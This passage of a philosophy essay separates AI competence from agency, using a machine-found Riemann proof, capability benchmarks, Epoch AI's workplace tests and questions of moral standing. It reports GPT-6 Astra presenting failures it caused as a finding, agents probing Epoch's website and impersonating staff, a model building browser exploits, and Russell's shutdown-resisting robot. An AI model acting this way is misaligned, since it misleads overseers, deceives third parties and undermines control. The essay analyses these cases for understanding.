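By this standard, users of Day made both kinds of attribution. In the weeks when Day was persistent, a user who thought it wanted to hear more about a subject could predict that it would return to that subject after she changed it, while a user who expected it only to respond to her latest message would have predicted the opposite. Attributing boredom to Day in the other weeks was probably less useful. It was instructed to switch topics at random, so a user who expected it to drop dull subjects and stay with interesting ones would often have been wrong. Day also told one user that it had just eaten leftover pizza, and believing this would not have helped her predict anything.

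An enactivist could accept these verdicts and still deny that Day is a basic agent. But the fact that researchers wrote Day's strategy does not by itself make the useful attribution an illusion. The participants who felt they had been talking to a puppet had learned where its goals came from. If they had gone back to the persistent version, they could still have correctly predicted that it would return to the subject.

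## What the gap means for judging AI capabilities

A user who correctly predicts that a chatbot will return to a subject has learned something useful about the chatbot, whether or not it is an agent. But when people see an impressive result, they tend to treat three questions as one: what the system can produce, what it can get done when its surroundings respond, and whether it is an agent.

Competence and agency don't always occur together, even in ordinary cases. An image classifier can label a million photographs correctly, but the labels have no effect unless somebody uses them. A thermostat can keep a house warm all winter, although it fails most philosophers' standards of agency. A two-year-old is plainly an agent, but she can't write a program or reliably carry a bowl of soup without spilling it.

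### A proof and its producer

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

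A much smaller proof shows why its origin doesn't matter. Suppose someone wants to prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number. She writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, and then

2a + 2b = 2(a + b)

A checker needs only the text of a proof to confirm that each step follows from the rules of arithmetic. If random keystrokes had produced the same text, it would prove the same theorem. The Riemann proof is likewise correct whether or not Claude is an agent.

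Most written work can't be judged from the text alone. A laboratory report that a water sample contains no lead is worthless if nobody tested the sample, however well written the report is. To judge it, we need to know what its author did.

Even the Riemann proof doesn't show how much Claude can do by itself. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". We can't tell from the finished steps who chose each one or what Claude did after an idea failed. We also can't tell from them how training shaped Claude's habits or whether Claude maintains itself, and Butlin's and the enactive standards depend on those facts.

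### Competence and performance

Narrow competence means only high performance on a bounded task. Cognitive scientists usually use "competence" more strictly, to mean an underlying ability, as distinct from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. For example, a student who memorised a leaked exam paper performs well without knowing the subject, while a pianist with a broken finger plays badly but still knows the piece.

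Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe performance as defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further evidence can overturn it. A language model may answer correctly because it saw the test questions during training, or because it relies on a superficial pattern that happens to match the right answers. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

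Careful experiments can separate these possibilities. In one, researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is", because "cabinet" is singular. Millière and Buckner report that modern models do well on a wide range of these tests. Researchers have also erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations. The model then became worse at choosing the verb, so it had been using that information.

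The test results are good evidence that language models are competent at English grammar. But nothing in the test responds to the model's choice, so the results can't show whether the model gets anything done.

### What fixed tests leave out

In a fixed question-and-answer test, a wrong answer lowers the score but doesn't change the questions that follow. In a long job, a mistake changes what the system has to deal with afterwards, and the result depends on whether the system detects the mistake.

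Suppose a job has n steps. The system gets each step right with probability p, and it notices and repairs a mistake with probability r. If the steps are independent and any unrepaired mistake ruins the job, then

probability of finishing = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

Two systems can each get 99 percent of steps right and still differ widely in how often they finish a 100-step job. A system that never repairs its mistakes finishes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. One that repairs nine mistakes in ten finishes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. Both would score 99 percent on a fixed test of single steps, because such a test measures the rate of correct steps (p) but not the rate of repair (r). Real mistakes often come in clusters, and many do little harm, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the difference.

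Games measure both together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report how well models played the strategy game *Slay the Spire* by clicking on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17 percent at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85 percent. The game is nearly a decade old and the models knew a lot about it from their training, so the researchers also tried its 2026 sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, but Astra won 35 percent of its runs there, so prior knowledge alone probably doesn't explain its success.

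A system can respond well within a game and still not improve from one game to the next. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a test in which models repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. The researchers found little evidence that the models learned from experience. Newer models with better ways of keeping notes might do better, but a test with a single attempt wouldn't show whether they do.

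### Six models at a research group's own work

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, have also tested models on tasks from their own jobs. In October 2026, they gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

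In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standards they apply to colleagues. They explain that a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. The leading models averaged 65 percent in October, and at that level a person still has to find and fix the mistakes.

In November, Hong (2026) reported results for six recent models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The leading models' scores in the two rounds differ from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

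| Model | Round | Capabilities index | Average on Epoch's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called Fable 5.2's score of 174 a record. The two November models were 17 points apart on the work tasks, though an employer who looked only at the index would have expected them to be about equally useful. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, as in October, a few unlucky runs could move an average by several points, but luck is a less likely explanation for a gap of 17.

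The models failed mostly because of poor judgement. In the November research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A system with that preference has little reason to revise its work, so it will probably have a low r no matter how often its individual steps are right.

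In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Astra had confused performance with competence, since the models had run out of tokens.

No model met the standard on any task, but this result needs careful interpretation. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If researchers remove tasks once models can do them, models will keep falling short on the tasks that remain. Unlike a new employee, the models also had no colleague to answer questions or comment on a draft. The study is still better evidence of what these systems can get done than a fixed test, because the models had to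 find context, use tools and decide when their work was finished.

None of this counts against basic agency, since an employee who hands in her first draft and thinks it is better than her colleague's is still acting as an agent.

### Two opposite errors

One error is to infer agency from output. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) come close to this in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They combine Floridi and Sanders's three criteria with Barandiaran and colleagues' criterion of normativity, and find that systems built on large models meet all four more fully than other kinds of AI. But their evidence of autonomy is that these models produce outputs without step-by-step guidance, which a pocket calculator also does. Their evidence of normativity is that the models optimise their responses toward goals other people defined, which Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly excluded.

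Wissuchek and Zschech want their standard to help organisations compare products, and it may do that well. They say that it doesn't require mental states. This becomes a problem if a manager reads "highest level of agency" and assumes that the system will notice when something has gone wrong. Astra's report on its pilot experiment would have looked like the work of a researcher who had checked her set-up.

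The opposite error is to infer that a system is weak or harmless because it isn't an agent. People often say that a language model only predicts the next word, and so can't really reason or plan. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. People who argue this way overlook the later training that rewards models for other things, and they treat the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what it does. Human beings can do algebra even though natural selection shaped them through reproduction.

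A cybersecurity test shows how badly this inference can fail. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the weaknesses from fixes that had not yet reached users. Such an attack works equally well whether or not the system that built it has any stake in the result.

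Estimates of what models can do also go out of date quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. An argument that software doesn't maintain itself is not a substitute for measuring them.

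### Why goal-directed behaviour matters for risk

Goal-directed behaviour makes a danger harder to contain, although some harms need no goal, such as a chatbot's wrong answer about the dose of a medicine. A fence around a minefield works because the mines stay where they are. A heat-seeking missile corrects its course when its target turns, so a precaution has to cover the different ways it might adjust. A pilot has every reason to treat the missile as pursuing her, even though by the enactive standard it is no more an agent than a thermostat, and it destroys itself when it succeeds.

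In October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during an alignment evaluation by an outside company, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents accessed no private data. People defending such a site urgently need to know whether the system will look for another route if they block one. The answer depends on the system's skill, persistence and access, and scores for goal-directedness can help predict it without settling whether the system is an agent.

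The lack of self-maintenance doesn't guarantee that a machine won't resist being switched off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so staying on serves its goal even though the robot has no stake in survival. The example doesn't show that any particular system will resist, since that depends on the system's training and on what it can work out.

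Butlin's instrumental standard is closer to what matters for judging capabilities, because it concerns outputs that a system produces for what they make possible later. But a network that had only learned to copy a dangerous system's every move would fail his standard and still do the same damage.

### One coding system under three questions

Claude's port of Bun can serve as an example. The system here is Claude's weights, the harness that ran its commands, and the notes and files it wrote during the 11 days. It excludes the supervising engineer, the compiler and the original program. The system has basic agency if it acts toward goals and adjusts to what happens, whoever assigned the goals.

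| Question | Evidence | Answer | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it produce? | The Rust code, which people can run beside the original | A translation of a very large program | Differences in behaviour that earlier checks missed |
| What can it get done? | A port of about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one supervisor | A long job with an exact standard for success and some human help | A record showing that the engineer often rescued it |
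| Is it a basic agent? | Sustained work on files, in surroundings that respond to each change | Probably yes | A test showing that it carries on regardless of the results it receives |

We can be most confident about the output, because we can examine the code without knowing how the system made it. Whether the system can get things done depends more on where we draw its boundary. If we count the engineer as part of the system, it certainly finished the port, but we have assessed a person and a machine together. If we don't count him, we need to know how often he stepped in and what would have happened if he hadn't.

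The size of the program is irrelevant to agency. Fixing a single line would be better evidence of agency if experimenters had varied the error message and found that the system changed its next step to fit the message. Nobody ran that experiment during the port, but a compiler rejects code that breaks its rules, and a system that ignored those rejections would be very unlikely to port half a million lines.

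A different standard would change only the last answer, about whether Claude has basic agency. Butlin would probably say yes if training had rewarded Claude for steps that bring results later. An enactivist would say no, because Claude's continued existence didn't depend on the port. They could all still agree on whether to use Claude for the next port.

### Agency and moral standing

Someone who accepts that this system is a basic agent may wonder whether it is also a moral patient, a being that others have duties toward for its own sake. Formosa and colleagues describe a traditional view, often attributed to Kant, that all moral agents, and only they, are moral patients. Animal ethicists have challenged this view because it would be wrong to torture a bear for fun even though a bear is not a moral agent.

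That leaves the possibility that every moral agent is still a moral patient. Floridi and Sanders called the idea of an exception "utterly unrealistic", since it would have to be an agent that nothing could affect. Formosa and colleagues think that a future AI system might be an exception, for a different reason. Their argument has two premises:

1. A system without consciousness might have a limited form of moral agency.
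2. Only a conscious being can be a moral patient, because it must be able to register through experience that something has promoted or frustrated its interests.

If both are true, such a system could have duties to us while we had none to it.

To support the first premise, Formosa and colleagues contrast an imagined advanced system with a toaster that lights up when it is too hot to touch. The toaster's designers wanted to prevent burns, but the toaster itself makes no judgement that it ought to warn anyone. The advanced system might identify what matters morally in many unfamiliar situations, weigh competing principles and decide accordingly. Formosa and colleagues admit that such a system might only appear to deliberate, and that anyone who thinks moral deliberation requires consciousness will reject the premise. They also say that the second premise needs more defence than they give it,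 partly because some people think we have duties to ecosystems.

Formosa and colleagues believe that a bacterium acts without consciousness. If they are right, and if moral standing requires consciousness, then a bacterium is an agent to which we owe nothing. By the same reasoning, basic agency would not be enough to make a coding system a moral patient.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, treat consciousness and a richer kind of agency, which they call robust agency, as two separate possible grounds for moral concern. By robust agency they mean roughly the pursuit of goals through states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, sometimes with reflection on those states. A being of this kind has projects, and stopping it from carrying them out might be bad for it even if it feels nothing. They argue there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon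 be conscious or robustly agentic, and that this is reason enough to prepare, but they don't claim that current systems are moral patients.

Formosa and colleagues discuss an imaginary Vulcan, who is conscious but never feels pleasure or pain. Most people would probably think it wrong to wreck his life's work. On their account, it is wrong because he consciously registers that someone has frustrated his interests. A defender of robust agency can say it is wrong because he had a life's work. The Vulcan has both consciousness and projects, so we can't use his case to decide between the two explanations. We would have to consider a being with projects but no consciousness, and people's intuitions about such a being are much less firm.

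Some philosophers, such as John Danaher, recommend caution when a system behaves in ways that would normally give it moral standing. Formosa and colleagues accept that there may be good practical reasons to treat such a system as if it were a moral patient, but deny that those reasons would make it one.
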